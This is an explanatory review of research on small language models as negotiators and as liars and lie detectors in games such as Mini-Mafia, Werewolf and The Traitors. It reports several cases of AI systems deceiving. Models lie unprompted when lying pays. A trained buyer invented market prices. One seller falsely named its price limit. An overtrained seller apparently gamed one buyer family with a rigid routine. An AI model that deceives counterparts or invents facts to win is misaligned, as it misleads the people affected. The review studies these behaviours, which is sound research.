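The original benchmark counted a secret as leaked when a missing tag exposed an agent's private notes. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues found that missing tags caused most of the leaks in their runs. They rewrote the parser to accept replies with minor errors and dropped the games in which it still found no valid answer. Even then, 69 percent of Llama 3 8B's answers and 45 percent of Qwen 2.5 7B's contained traces of private notes, compared with none of Phi-4's.

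They also found two errors in the original scoring code that could inflate results. The code lowered the main negotiator's minimum score by 10 points, and when the final deal was unreadable, it scored that negotiator's last readable one instead. Correcting these errors may partly explain why Llama 2 13B dropped from 57 percent in the original paper to 30 percent, as may compression, since the replication ran this model at 8 bits per parameter. In García and colleagues' version, the same model rarely finished a game. A small model's score on this benchmark thus depends heavily on how lenient the software is.

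The simple rule in the last row of the table did better than every small model in the same replication except Qwen 2.5 7B, which was only 2 points ahead. The rule works without any discussion between the parties. It goes through them in turn and changes the deal, one randomly chosen issue at a time, until the current party reaches its minimum, then moves on to the next party. It found a deal that all six parties could accept in 47 percent of games, against 25 percent for Qwen.

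One version of the game isn't enough to rank models reliably. On the standard version, Mistral-Small, an open-weight model above the size limit for small models, reached an acceptable deal in 80 percent of games, compared with 55 percent for GPT-4o mini. On another version with different roles and scores, Mistral-Small reached no acceptable deals in 20 games, while GPT-4o mini again reached one in 55 percent.

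### Doing as well without talking

García and colleagues also let the main negotiator work alone. GPT-4o mini found an acceptable deal in 80 percent of games when it talked with the other parties, 80 percent when it reasoned alone over six rounds, and 90 percent when it answered alone after a single round. Qwen 2.5 32B found one in 60 percent of games when it talked with the other parties. Alone, it proposed the same acceptable deal every time.

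One reason is that the negotiator can guess the other parties' wishes from the public description. For instance, nearby cities fear losing tourists, so it can offer them $300 million, halfway between nothing and the maximum of $600 million.

The payoffs are another reason, because most acceptable deals can't be improved for one party without hurting another. García and colleagues count 77 acceptable deals among the 720 possible ones, and 62 of those 77 are Pareto-efficient in this sense. The game therefore rewards a plausible compromise in the right format much more than it rewards persuasion or finding good trades.

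This finding comes from a commercial model of undisclosed size and a 32-billion-parameter model. Nobody has reported the same check for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, which may be worse at guessing what the other parties want. Still, the smaller models' low scores aren't evidence that they communicate badly, since stronger models could succeed without communicating.

### Training small models to sell

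Tabacof and Joglekar tested whether practice helps by training four Gemma 4 models, with 2.3, 4.5, 12 and 31 billion parameters, to sell goods and services to a buyer played by another model. The 31-billion-parameter model doesn't count as small here. The two smallest models store 5.1 and 8 billion parameters but use fewer of them in each calculation.

The seller and the buyer negotiate a contract with 7 to 10 terms over at most 12 rounds. They want opposite things on some terms, such as the price, and have independent preferences on others, so they can trade one term for another. Neither side knows how much each term matters to the other. In one test game, a buyer offered $40,000 for a car that the trained 12-billion-parameter seller had priced at $42,500. The seller agreed to the lower price if the buyer also took a service plan and accessories. The buyer later kept the service plan but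 dropped the accessories, and the seller accepted.

After each practice game, the software computes a reward:

> Reward = utility of the deal (or −0.3 if there is no deal) − 0.05 × share of unreadable seller turns − 0.05 × (rounds after the ninth ÷ 3)

A deal worth 0.60 reached in round 11, with every turn readable, scores 0.60 − 0.05 × 2/3, or about 0.57. Failing to agree scores worse than accepting the worst possible contract, so the seller never has a good reason to walk away. The study therefore can't show whether the seller would walk away when it should.

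At each training step, the model plays 16 scenarios eight times each. The software compares each game with the other seven plays of the same scenario and adjusts the model's parameters to make the replies from the better games more likely. The learning rate sets the size of these adjustments. Tabacof and Joglekar first trained all four models at the same rate for 104 steps, and then tried a rate three times as high for 56 steps.

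The practice buyers were GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, and the test buyers were Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, which the sellers had not faced before. Each version of each seller (an "arm") played the same 1,152 negotiations: 64 sets of preferences in each of nine kinds of business, each against both test buyers. The score is the utility of the deal, or −0.3 for no deal.

| Seller | Untrained | Standard rate | Gain at standard rate | Tripled rate |
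|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 2.3B | 0.422 | 0.424 | +0.001 | 0.460 |
| Gemma 4 4.5B | 0.429 | 0.453 | +0.023 | 0.518 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.525 | 0.588 | +0.063 | 0.601 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.542 | 0.620 | +0.078 | 0.623 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.515 | | | |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 0.504 | | | |

(Some gains differ from the gaps between the scores by 0.001 because of rounding.)

At the standard rate, the smallest model showed no overall improvement. The average value of its completed deals rose from 0.469 to 0.496, but the share of negotiations it closed fell from 93.9 to 90.9 percent, and the penalty for failed talks cancelled the gain. Either measure alone would have been misleading.

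With the learning rate tripled, the 2.3-billion-parameter model gained 0.037 over its untrained version, and the 4.5-billion-parameter model gained 0.089, the largest gain in the study. The training records suggest that the standard rate had barely changed the smallest model, so the earlier flat result came at least partly from the learning rate. For the 12- and 31-billion-parameter models, the higher rate had no detectable advantage over the longer training at the standard rate.

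Size still mattered after this correction. The trained 2.3-billion-parameter model scored well below the untrained 12-billion-parameter one, and the trained 4.5-billion-parameter model only came close to it.

### Did a 12-billion-parameter model beat the largest ones?

With the tripled rate, the trained 12-billion-parameter seller scored 0.086 above Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.097 above GPT-5.6-Terra. The untrained version had already scored as high as both. These results suggest that prompted models of very different sizes do about equally well in this game, and that a model that practises the game outscores models that haven't.

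The score also counts only the seller's side. Terra kept a smaller share of the total value than the untrained Gemma, but its deals were worth slightly more to the two parties together (1.21 against 1.17), so someone who cares about cooperation might prefer Terra. Tabacof and Joglekar did not test a simple fixed-rule seller, so we don't know how much of a 0.5 score requires skill. In the six-party game, such a rule beat most of the small models.

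Much of the trained seller's gain came from the buyer's loss. For the 12-billion-parameter model at the standard rate, the buyer's loss equalled 88 percent of the seller's gain, and the joint value of the deals did not detectably rise. At the tripled rate, the buyer's loss was 55 percent of the seller's gain and the joint value rose by 0.035, so this version also made some better trades.

The trained model's opening moves also changed. At the tripled rate, the 12-billion-parameter seller named concrete terms in its first message in 77 percent of games, up from 2 percent. On average, these demands would have been worth 0.74 to the seller, and it settled for about 0.13 less. A high first demand can pull the final deal towards it, but this can't fully explain the gains, because the 4.5-billion-parameter model improved the most and opened with terms in only 21 percent of games.

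### A gain against one family of buyers

Tabacof and Joglekar also trained the smallest model at ten times the standard rate. Its score rose to 0.473, slightly above the 0.460 of the tripled-rate version. It gained 0.112 against Terra, which belongs to the same GPT family as the practice buyers, but showed no detectable gain against Claude Sonnet 5 (−0.012, with an interval from −0.040 to +0.017).

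In the transcripts, this seller began 53 percent of its turns with "I appreciate", and 92 percent of its turns contained stray fragments of computer code that the buyer could see. In failed negotiations, it kept making counteroffers without conceding anything. Its deal rate fell to 87.6 percent. It had apparently learned a rigid routine that worked on GPT buyers, and testing it only with Terra as the buyer would have made this look like a real improvement in negotiation.

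Only this version had the problem. The smallest model trained at the tripled rate had a narrower gap between the two buyers than the same model without training. But the study used only one test buyer per family, so it can't separate an effect of the GPT family from one specific to Terra.

Tabacof and Joglekar warn against reading their results as a law about size, for several reasons:

- They trained each version only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary if they repeated the training. Their intervals cover only the choice of scenarios, in which negotiations that share a set of preferences count as one group.
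- The two smallest models have a different architecture from the two largest. About half of the rise in gains occurs between 4.5 and 12 billion parameters, exactly where the architecture changes.
- All models took the same number of training steps at a given rate, but each step takes more computation for a larger model. The largest used 6 to 13 times as much as the smallest.
- On used-car sales, a kind of business the sellers had not practised, only two of the eight training gains were clearly above zero. There were just 128 such games per seller, and the researchers skipped a planned extension because of its cost.

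The paper also reports that an early version of its test software removed the seller's message before the buyer could read it, and had other faults. Fixing the software changed some scores by up to 0.4, several times the largest gain from training. None of the published results come from the faulty version.

### Training on six games at once

In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked whether learning one game helps a small model in others. Their method, SocialRL, trains a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by rewarding it at the end of each game for the quality of the outcome. A second, smaller model learns to predict the reward, and training makes the Qwen3 model more likely to repeat choices that turn out better than predicted. For the two games about prices, the model first had to imitate example negotiations because it rarely opened with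 a low offer on its own.

In three of the six games, the reward also depends on how good a deal was possible, which keeps a model from looking skilled just because its scenario was easy. The software computes a fair and efficient reference deal for each scenario and gives the most credit for improvements near it. An outcome worth 0.6 earns a reward of about 0.64 if the reference deal is worth 0.5, but only about 0.35 if the reference deal is worth 0.8.

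The researchers trained six specialists, one per game, and compared them with prompted GPT models.

| Game | Untrained 4B | Trained 4B specialist | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.583 | 0.656 | 0.663 | 0.665 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.476 | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.559 |
| Haggling over second-hand goods | 0.318 | 0.583 | 0.577 | 0.746 |
| Job contract | 0.479 | 0.594 | 0.579 | 0.590 |
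| Meeting time | 0.301 | 0.540 | 0.643 | 0.702 |
| Buying in an online marketplace | 0.174 | 0.838 | 0.727 | 0.985 |
| Average | 0.389 | 0.619 | 0.613 | 0.708 |

On average, the specialists matched GPT-5.2 and came close to GPT-4.1 (0.625). GPT-5.5 did better than the specialists in five of the six games without special training for them, so the paper's summary overstates the result when it says that the specialists match or exceed the GPT-5 family in each game.

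Almost half of the total improvement came from the marketplace game. The untrained model told the seller its maximum price or its budget in 62 percent of its opening messages, and its first offer averaged 96 percent of that maximum. After training, it almost never revealed the limit, and its first offer averaged 36 percent of it. In the second-hand game, the untrained buyer had a target of $209 for an item listed at $275. It offered $209 at once and paid the full $275. The trained buyer started at $150, turned down $250 and paid $190.

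A high deal rate can also be a bad sign. When Hua and colleagues had trained their model only on the marketplace, it arranged a meeting in 92 percent of meeting games, but 63 percent of games were worth nothing to the person it represented. After training on the meeting game, it arranged a meeting in only 74 percent of games, and the share of worthless outcomes fell to 35 percent. But the trained buyer also began making up market prices to support its offers.

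**Transfer between games** depended on how similar they were. Training on second-hand goods raised the marketplace score from 0.174 to 0.491, and training on the marketplace raised the second-hand score from 0.318 to 0.502. The two games about dividing items helped each other only slightly, by no more than the variation between repeated tests. Training on meeting times made performance worse in other kinds of negotiation, lowering the second-hand score to 0.167 and the job-contract score to 0.311.

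Hua and colleagues then trained a single model on all six games, one after another. They put the meeting game first, so that later training could repair the damage, and placed the two price games next to each other. The resulting model averaged 0.627, compared with 0.584 for a random order and 0.562 for an order designed to be bad. These scores support their ordering, but they tried only three of the 720 possible orders and tested each model on ten scenarios per game.

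A method that uses less compute trains one model to imitate the specialists' word choices while it plays. The model reached 0.597 after 60 training steps. So one small model can have most of these skills at once, provided it has practised all the games.

### Does reasoning first help?

Many models can write out private reasoning before they answer, and some let the user switch this on or off. Hakimov and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Thought*, compared the two settings in three negotiation games that models played against copies of themselves. Reasoning improved GPT-5's results by 31.4 percent but raised its cost by almost 400 percent. GPT-5 is a large commercial model, so a small model may not benefit as much.

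The evidence on smaller models is mixed. In García and colleagues' replication, GPT-4o mini reached an acceptable deal in 30 percent of games without instructions to reason in steps and in 70 percent with the full set of instructions. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues used a slightly different set of steps and got 65 percent without the instructions and 60 percent with them. Both results are imprecise because the studies ran only 10 and 20 games per setting, respectively. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, never ended the six-party game with an acceptable deal.

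Hua and colleagues told their untrained 4-billion-parameter model to work out what the other side wanted, choose a move and predict the reaction. Its average score over four games fell from 0.454 to 0.353, and its score in the job-contract game fell by more than half. When they instead trained the model on examples of such reasoning written by GPT-5.2, its average rose to 0.546. Training on GPT-5.2's moves without the reasoning gave 0.500.

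The untrained model guessed the other side's preferences correctly 62 percent of the time and its next move about 54 percent of the time. Among the trained versions, those that predicted the next move better also earned more, while accuracy about preferences had little relation to earnings. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini hardly did better when told the counterpart's hidden price limit. In both cases, the models mainly struggled to use what they knew about the other side to choose a good offer.

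## Can small models tell when another agent is lying?

A negotiator often has to act on claims it cannot check, such as what a rival has offered or how large a budget is. In the few games that have tested small models on such claims, the models appear to detect lies only slightly better than chance. Random guessing would win half the games in the largest test. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters won 56 to 58 percent, and some much larger models did no better.

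### What counts as detection

Suppose a seller falsely tells a buyer that someone else has offered $9,000 for a car. Researchers can look for detection in what the buyer says or does:

- **A judgement on a statement.** The test software asks the buyer whether the other offer is real.
- **A vote against a player.** In a social deduction game, the players vote on whom to throw out, and a vote against the liar counts as a success.
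- **A change in behaviour.** The buyer stays at $8,000, when it would have offered more if it had believed the seller.

These signs can conflict. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, report a game in which Claude Sonnet 4, a large commercial model, wrote that it was leaning toward believing an honest player and then voted against her. Behaviour is also ambiguous, since a buyer may refuse to raise its offer only because it has no more money.

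Many studies report only how often each side wins, and win rates don't cleanly measure any of these signs. The honest side may win because the liar was clumsy, or lose because one good detective couldn't convince the others. In another of Costa and Vicente's games, Mistral 7B played the killer and answered an accusation with a dream about a red rose and a moonlit grave. GPT-5 Mini had to choose between the two players and voted against the accuser. But the killer voted against a third player, which left a three-way tie. The software broke the tie at random and jailed the killer, so the honest side won even though GPT-5 Mini had voted against the wrong player.

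### How to score a lie detector

Judgements on single statements are easier to score, but accuracy, the most obvious measure, can mislead. Suppose that 20 of 100 statements are lies, and that a model flags 5 of the lies and 4 of the truths. It is right about those 5 lies and the other 76 truths, so its accuracy is 81 percent, one point higher than that of a program that never flags anything.

Recall, the share of lies caught, shows the problem, since this model caught only 5 of 20 lies, or 25 percent. Recall alone is no better, because a program that flags every statement as a lie catches every lie. Balanced accuracy avoids both problems by averaging recall with the share of true statements not flagged. Here, the average of 25 and 95 percent is 60 percent.

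| Detector | Accuracy | Lies caught | Truths wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 81% | 25% | 5% | 60% |
| Never flags | 80% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Flags everything | 20% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Any detector that ignores the content of the statements gets a balanced accuracy of about 50 percent, however many of the statements are lies. Of the 9 statements the model flagged as lies, 5 were lies, a precision of 56 percent. If an agent broke off a deal at every flag, almost half of the deals it broke off would be with honest partners.

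People aren't very good at detecting lies either. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges. Without training or special aids, people were right 54 percent of the time. They identified 47 percent of lies and 61 percent of truths, so their balanced accuracy was also 54 percent. The comparison with the results below is rough because these judges assessed speakers in real time, while a model in a game reads text and may know who gains from lying.

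### How well small models do

Costa and Vicente designed a game called Mini-Mafia, in which the result mostly reflects a single judgement. The four players are a mafioso, a detective and two villagers. During the night, the software has the mafioso kill a random villager and tells the detective who the mafioso is. The three survivors hold two rounds of discussion and then vote on whom to arrest. The mafioso and the detective normally vote against each other, so the vote depends on which of them the remaining villager believes.

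Ten models played each role. For each role, a model played 100 games with each of five partner models, and the partner took both of the other roles. The table shows the percentage of these 500 games that the model's side won.

| Model | As villager (detecting) | As mafioso (deceiving) | As detective (disclosing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 56 | 27 | 50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58 | 21 | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56 | 20 | 23 |
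| GPT-5 Mini | 58 | 28 | 74 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 59 | 25 | 68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 63 | 33 | 63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54 | 36 | 71 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71 | 40 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72 | 37 | 72 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 84 | 35 | 73 |

The first three models are small and date from 2023 and 2024. As villagers, they did about as well as GPT-5 Mini and slightly better than Claude Sonnet 4. Their results depended on which model played the detective and the mafioso. They won 64 or 65 games out of 100 when GPT-5 Mini played both roles, but only 46 to 50 when Mistral 7B did. Apparently they could make some use of a clear accusation but none of a muddled one.

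Llama 3.1 8B had a bigger problem as the detective. In 70 percent of its games it never revealed its role, so the villager had no testimony to weigh. GPT-5 Mini revealed its role in the first round almost every time. A group of small models could therefore fail to catch a liar because the one agent that knows the truth doesn't share it.

**Separating the three skills.** Costa and Vicente also fitted a formula to all 14,000 games:

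> logit(*p*) = *v* × (*m* − *d*)

Here *p* is the probability that the mafioso wins, and logit(*p*) is the logarithm of the odds, *p* / (1 − *p*). The mafioso's skill at deceiving is *m*, the detective's skill at disclosing is *d*, and *v* is how strongly the villager responds to the difference *m* − *d*. When the detective is ahead by 1 (*m* − *d* = −1) and *v* is 0, the villager votes at random and the mafioso wins half the games. The mafioso wins 27 percent if *v* is 1 and 12 percent if *v* is 2.

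The fit can separate the skills because each model meets different partners in each role. For ten models, the formula requires fitting only 30 numbers, which can then be used to predict results for all 1,000 possible line-ups. Costa and Vicente tested 140 line-ups, repeatedly fitting the formula to four-fifths of them and predicting the rest. The average squared error was 0.0073, compared with 0.0312 for always predicting 50 percent.

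However, *v* measures how reliably a villager sides with the more convincing speaker, which is not quite the same as recognising the truth. If the mafioso is ahead by 1, a villager with *v* = 2 loses 88 percent of the time, more often than one who guesses. A villager with a high *v* is a good detector as long as honest detectives are usually more convincing than liars.

Speaking order and formatting errors also affect the votes. Detectives won 72 percent of the games in which they spoke last, compared with 65 percent overall. The software replaced unreadable votes with random ones, so models that often break the format score closer to chance than they otherwise would. The rankings also depend on the prompt. When the researchers cut the instructions from about 800 words to 12, the new deception scores correlated only moderately with the old ones (0.5).

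Unlike Mini-Mafia, where one honest player knows who the liar is, the simpler game Carrot-Parsnip gives inside information only to the liar. One of the five players is secretly the parsnip, and the other four are carrots. After three rounds of talk they vote, and a player with at least three votes is voted out. The carrots win only if they vote out the parsnip. If they always agreed on a random player, they would win 20 percent of the time.

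The carrots won 25 percent of 250 games that GPT-4o mini played against itself. Chance alone would produce a win rate at least that high about one time in 40, so the model may be slightly able to spot the parsnip, or slightly bad at hiding when it plays the parsnip. Five models then played a tournament in which one model played all four carrots and one played the parsnip.

| Model | Games won as the carrots (of 50) | Games won as the parsnip (of 50) |
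|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 39 | 32 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16 | 38 |
| Ministral 8B | 13 | 32 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 11 | 25 |

The designer's table has these two column headings the other way round, almost certainly by mistake. The accompanying text describes Grok as the best at finding the parsnip, and GPT-4o mini's 25 percent against itself also fits that text.

Ministral 8B is the only small model here. It won 13 times as the carrots, slightly more than the 10 wins expected if they agreed on a random player. Luck alone would produce 13 or more wins about one time in five. It did no worse than GPT-4o mini or Claude Haiku 3.

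Grok's much better result came from responding to more than a different writing style. In most of its games as the carrots, the parsnip was the only player that wasn't Grok, so the four copies might have voted out whoever wrote differently. The designer checked this with 100 games between four Groks and one Claude Haiku 3. The Groks voted Haiku out in 46 percent of games when it was the parsnip and 10 percent when it was an ordinary carrot. No one ran the same check on Ministral 8B.

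An agent that hears a confession shouldn't need any skill at detecting lies. *MIRAGE* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with older small models in murder mysteries where the culprit confessed. After each round of conversation, the characters scored one another for trust and suspicion. The paper's trust index is the trust score as a percentage of the two scores combined, so 6 points of trust and 4 of suspicion give an index of 60.

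Qwen2 7B played the culprits, and four other models with 7 to 9 billion parameters played the innocent characters. The researchers compared normal games with games in which they forced the culprits to confess. They scored each vote by the culprit's rank, with 100 for first place, 50 for second, 33 for third and so on.

| Model | Trust index, no confession | Trust index, confession | Vote score, no confession | Vote score, confession |
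|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 51.0 | 50.7 | 39 | 25 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 73.0 | 69.1 | 50 | 46 |
| GLM-4 9B | 57.8 | 55.9 | 39 | 24 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 55.7 | 57.6 | 31 | 50 |

Trust hardly changed, and Cai and colleagues conclude that most of the models kept trusting characters who had admitted their guilt. They describe Yi-1.5 9B as the exception that became more suspicious. However, its index rose, which means more trust under their formula, even though its votes moved towards the culprit.

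The trust index may understate the models' reaction to confessions. In the paper's main results, the index averages trust over all the characters in a story, including the innocent ones. If the confession figures use the same average, one guilty character among as many as ten could barely change them. The votes are stronger evidence that the models ignored the confessions, because for three of the four models the culprit ranked lower after confessing than before. But the researchers lacked the resources to repeat the games, so some of these changes may be noise.

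In the main MIRAGE results, which come from self-play, Qwen2 7B had a vote score of 52, ahead of GPT-4o with 47 and GPT-4 with 35. Qwen2 7B may have scored higher because the culprits it played were worse at hiding.

### Who decides what was a lie?

*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) adapts the game Werewolf to record players' judgements of every statement, whereas a vote shows only whom a model suspects. The eight players are two werewolves, four villagers, a seer who can inspect one player each night and a doctor who can protect one. After each public statement, the speaker privately labels it as honest or deceptive, and the other players say whether they think it was deceptive. The software then compares their judgements with the speaker's label.

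The paper reports 100 games but does not name the model that played them, so it isn't evidence about small models in particular. It gives the listeners' accuracy as 52 percent, but its own counts give 57 percent. By those counts, listeners caught 57 percent of the statements that speakers labelled deceptive and wrongly flagged 44 percent of the honest ones, a balanced accuracy of about 57 percent. Speakers labelled 72 percent of the judged statements deceptive, so flagging every statement would have been 72 percent accurate.

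The labels are the main weakness of this test. Villagers have little reason to lie, yet they labelled 107 of their 150 statements deceptive, almost the same share as the werewolves (56 of 74). Many of these were cautious omissions or hedges, so a listener that trusted a careful villager would lose points for failing to detect deception.

The amount of data is also unclear. The paper reports 7,320 statements, but its breakdown by role contains 324, which is only ten games at the reported average of 32.4 statements per game.

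The werewolves won 70 of the 100 games, the villagers won 10, and the other 20 had no winner. By the end, villagers suspected the werewolves (46 percent) less than the seer (54 percent) or the doctor (52 percent), who were on the villagers' side. The seer and the doctor often held back information for good reasons, and the others seem to have mistaken this for dishonesty.

Some studies avoid self-assigned labels by treating everything the liar's side says as deceptive, but this can count true statements as lies. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,404 statements from 150 Werewolf games played in Chinese by 12 models, including large ones such as Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2. The researchers did not check whether any statement was true, and they warn that a wolf may state facts and a villager may be honestly mistaken.

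Among players without special powers, wolves used more words that express certainty than villagers did, and also more that express uncertainty. They seemed to use more emotional language too, but that difference almost disappeared without one word, *tai* ("too", as in "too much of a coincidence").

Five language models then had to guess from single statements whether the speaker was a wolf or a villager. They were right 61 to 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Guessing a speaker's role is a different ability from detecting lies, so these scores can't be compared directly with the lower human figure for lie detection. Wolves know who their teammates are and have different goals from villagers, so they may sound different even when they tell the truth.

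A further check by Cui and colleagues supports this reading. A simple text classifier separated the wolves' side from the good side with 86 percent accuracy, and the same kind of classifier separated the good side's special roles from its ordinary villagers with 90 percent accuracy. Both figures may be too high, because the training and test statements could come from the same game. A detector trained on such games could learn how a seer or a wolf usually talks and then accuse an honest agent whose job makes it talk in a similar way.

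### What earlier conversation adds

A single message often contains little evidence of lying, but earlier messages might reveal a contradiction. *Looking Into The Past* (Clay, Jimenez-Ruiz and Madhyastha, 2026) tested this on 2,384 messages from 20 games of Avalon, a hidden-role game, played by people. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a commercial model of undisclosed size, judged each message once by itself and once with all the earlier messages from the same game.

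With the history, its accuracy rose from 38 to 70 percent, but its balanced accuracy rose only from 52.0 to 52.5 percent. Only 18 percent of the messages were deceptive, so answering "true" every time would have given 82 percent accuracy.

These figures imply that the history mostly made Gemini less suspicious. Without it, Gemini called about 74 percent of the lies and 70 percent of the truths deceptive. With it, those shares fell to about 26 and 21 percent. Clay and colleagues present the higher accuracy as an improvement, but Gemini had become hardly any better at telling lies from truths. They also say they had trouble labelling the messages themselves, so some of Gemini's errors may be errors in the labels.

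Some evidence suggests that longer games help. Agarwal and colleagues report that average suspicion of the werewolves rose from 52 to 62 percent over the rounds, while suspicion of the villagers and the doctor stayed around 45 percent. The rise conflicts with the same paper's final suspicion scores, which put the villagers' suspicion of werewolves at 46 percent. Even if the rise is real, players in later rounds had also seen votes and killings, so it can't be attributed to conversation alone.

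None of this shows whether a small model would benefit from a longer history. A longer history would in principle give the model more to compare, but also more text to keep track of.

### Does lying improve faster than detection?

If models improve faster at lying than at detecting lies as they become more capable, small models would be at a growing disadvantage against the agents they meet. This idea comes largely from *The Traitors*, in which three traitors, prompted to deceive, hide among seven faithful players. Each night the traitors remove one faithful player, and each day everyone talks and votes somebody out. Each of the three models tested played ten games, taking all ten roles in every game.

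| Model | Faithful votes that hit a traitor | Traitors who survived |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 93% |

The paper concludes that GPT-4o is better at deceiving but more easily deceived, and that deception may therefore scale faster than detection. On the first day, six faithful players and three traitors are left, so a faithful player who votes at random among the other eight picks a traitor 38 percent of the time. Faithful GPT-4o players did far worse than chance, so something must have steered their votes away from the traitors, perhaps the traitors' own accusations.

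But the experiment can't show whether GPT-4o lies well or detects lies badly, because GPT-4o played only against itself. There is also no clear trend with size. DeepSeek-V3, a large model released after GPT-4o, scored almost the same as GPT-4o-mini. The survival rate for those two also varied widely between games, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points.

When different models play each other, the pattern changes. In Carrot-Parsnip, Grok 4.1 Fast led only in detection. It won 39 of 50 games as the carrots, while the next best model won 16. As the parsnip it won 32, the same as Ministral 8B and fewer than Llama 4 Maverick. Similarly, Grok 3 Mini was the best villager in Mini-Mafia by 12 points but only an average mafioso among the larger models.

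In other results, the liars did better. In a few extra games of Carrot-Parsnip, the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the parsnip and won all 20 against Grok 4.1 Fast. Against Ministral 8B it won nine of ten and drew the other because the carrots threw nobody out. When Sonnet 4.5 faced copies of itself, the carrots won three of nine games. So a weak detector may have almost no chance against a much stronger liar, even if detection and deception improve at the same pace.

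Mini-Mafia allows the most direct comparison between small and large models. DeepSeek V3.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were 10 to 20 percentage points better than the three small models at both deceiving and detecting. Claude Sonnet 4 was better only at deceiving. So far, the two skills seem to vary by model more than they follow a common rule.

A proper test of the effect of size would compare models of several sizes from one family, trained in the same way. Each model would face the same liars when detecting lies and the same detectors when lying. None of these studies did that, and most of the models they compared differ in developer and training as well as size.

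## Do small models themselves lie or break promises in these games?

Small models mislead the other side when haggling over a price. In the most direct test, a 9-billion-parameter model was about as misleading as four large commercial models. Even when it knew more than the other side, it usually got the smaller share of the gain. Training an 8-billion-parameter model to earn more lowered its honesty score. The evidence on broken promises comes from larger models.

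### How a test can score dishonesty

To score a statement as a lie, the experimenter has to know what the model knew when it made the statement. In one game run by Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, Claude Opus 4.7 sold a loaf of bread and told the buyer that it couldn't go below $2.30. The control program had set its limit at $1.32, so the claim was false. The seller could also have misled the buyer without a false statement, or simply not mentioned its limit, which is normal in bargaining. The researchers' honesty scale separates these cases:

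- **0:** lies outright about its price limit
- **1:** makes misleading claims that are technically true
- **2:** holds back unfavourable information without misleading
- **3:** is fairly open but still pursues its own interest
- **4:** helps the other side even against its own interest.

A player that announces "I will cooperate" and then defects has broken a promise. It may have planned to defect, or it may have changed its mind after hearing the others. An experimenter can separate these cases by asking for a private plan before the announcement. The experimenter can also make the model choose its move before it speaks, so that a false description of the move can't be a change of mind.

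A mismatch can also be a mistake, especially in a small model that loses track of what it chose. A good test therefore includes a version in which lying brings no benefit. If the false statements are just as common there, they are probably errors.

### When the rules assign the lie

In social deduction games, a saboteur that admits its role will usually lose. When a model lies as the saboteur, it shows that it can play the part it was given, but this is little evidence of whether it would deceive anyone without such a role.

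*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* covers 1,100 games of *Among Us*, 100 for each of 11 combinations of group size and number of saboteurs. Llama 3.2 played every role. The paper doesn't say which size of the model it used, and Llama 3.2 ranges from 1 to 90 billion parameters, so these results may not come from a small model.

Gemini classified the players' statements as falsification (saying something false), concealment (leaving out relevant facts) or equivocation (being vague in a misleading way). On a sample of 50 statements, it agreed with human coders 86 percent of the time, while two human coders agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. Equivocation made up 91.2 percent of the deceptive speech, falsification 2.2 percent and concealment 0.7 percent, and the rest was missing or unreadable. None of the three types of deception reliably predicted who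 won.

The paper suggests that training for truthfulness pushes the model from lies towards vagueness. But the saboteurs also had few chances to lie outright, because they rarely made factual claims. In a separate classification, about 98 percent of all statements were directives, such as a proposal to check a certain room, and only 1.7 percent of the saboteurs' statements asserted a fact. The paper also has no category for honest speech, so some of the "equivocation" may have been ordinary vague talk.

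### Lies that nobody asked for

A test of unprompted deception has to leave out any role or instruction that calls for lying, and it has to vary whether a lie would help. Taylor and Bergen (2025) did both in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?* They also preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data.

In the games, two players each chose between options A and B. The tested model chose first, then wrote a free-form message to the other player, who had not yet chosen. A trial counted as a lie if the message indicated the option the model had not chosen. GPT-4o mini and a person who didn't know the experimental condition both labelled the messages, and a second person helped settle disagreements.

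The main game was Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. A false message can win the game if the other player believes it. In one comparison condition, the other player had already chosen, so the message could not affect the result. In another, every outcome was worth zero points. The table shows the number of lies in each condition, out of 144 trials.

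| Model | A lie could help | Other player had already chosen | All outcomes worth zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7 | 2 | 8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Opus | 32 | 5 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet | 41 | 13 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41 | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 71 | 25 | 32 |

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and none is a small open-weight model, though Claude Haiku belongs to the small commercial tier. The five models at the bottom of the table lied significantly more when a lie could help, which is hard to explain as random error. Mixtral lied about as often when nothing was at stake, so its false messages may have been mistakes.

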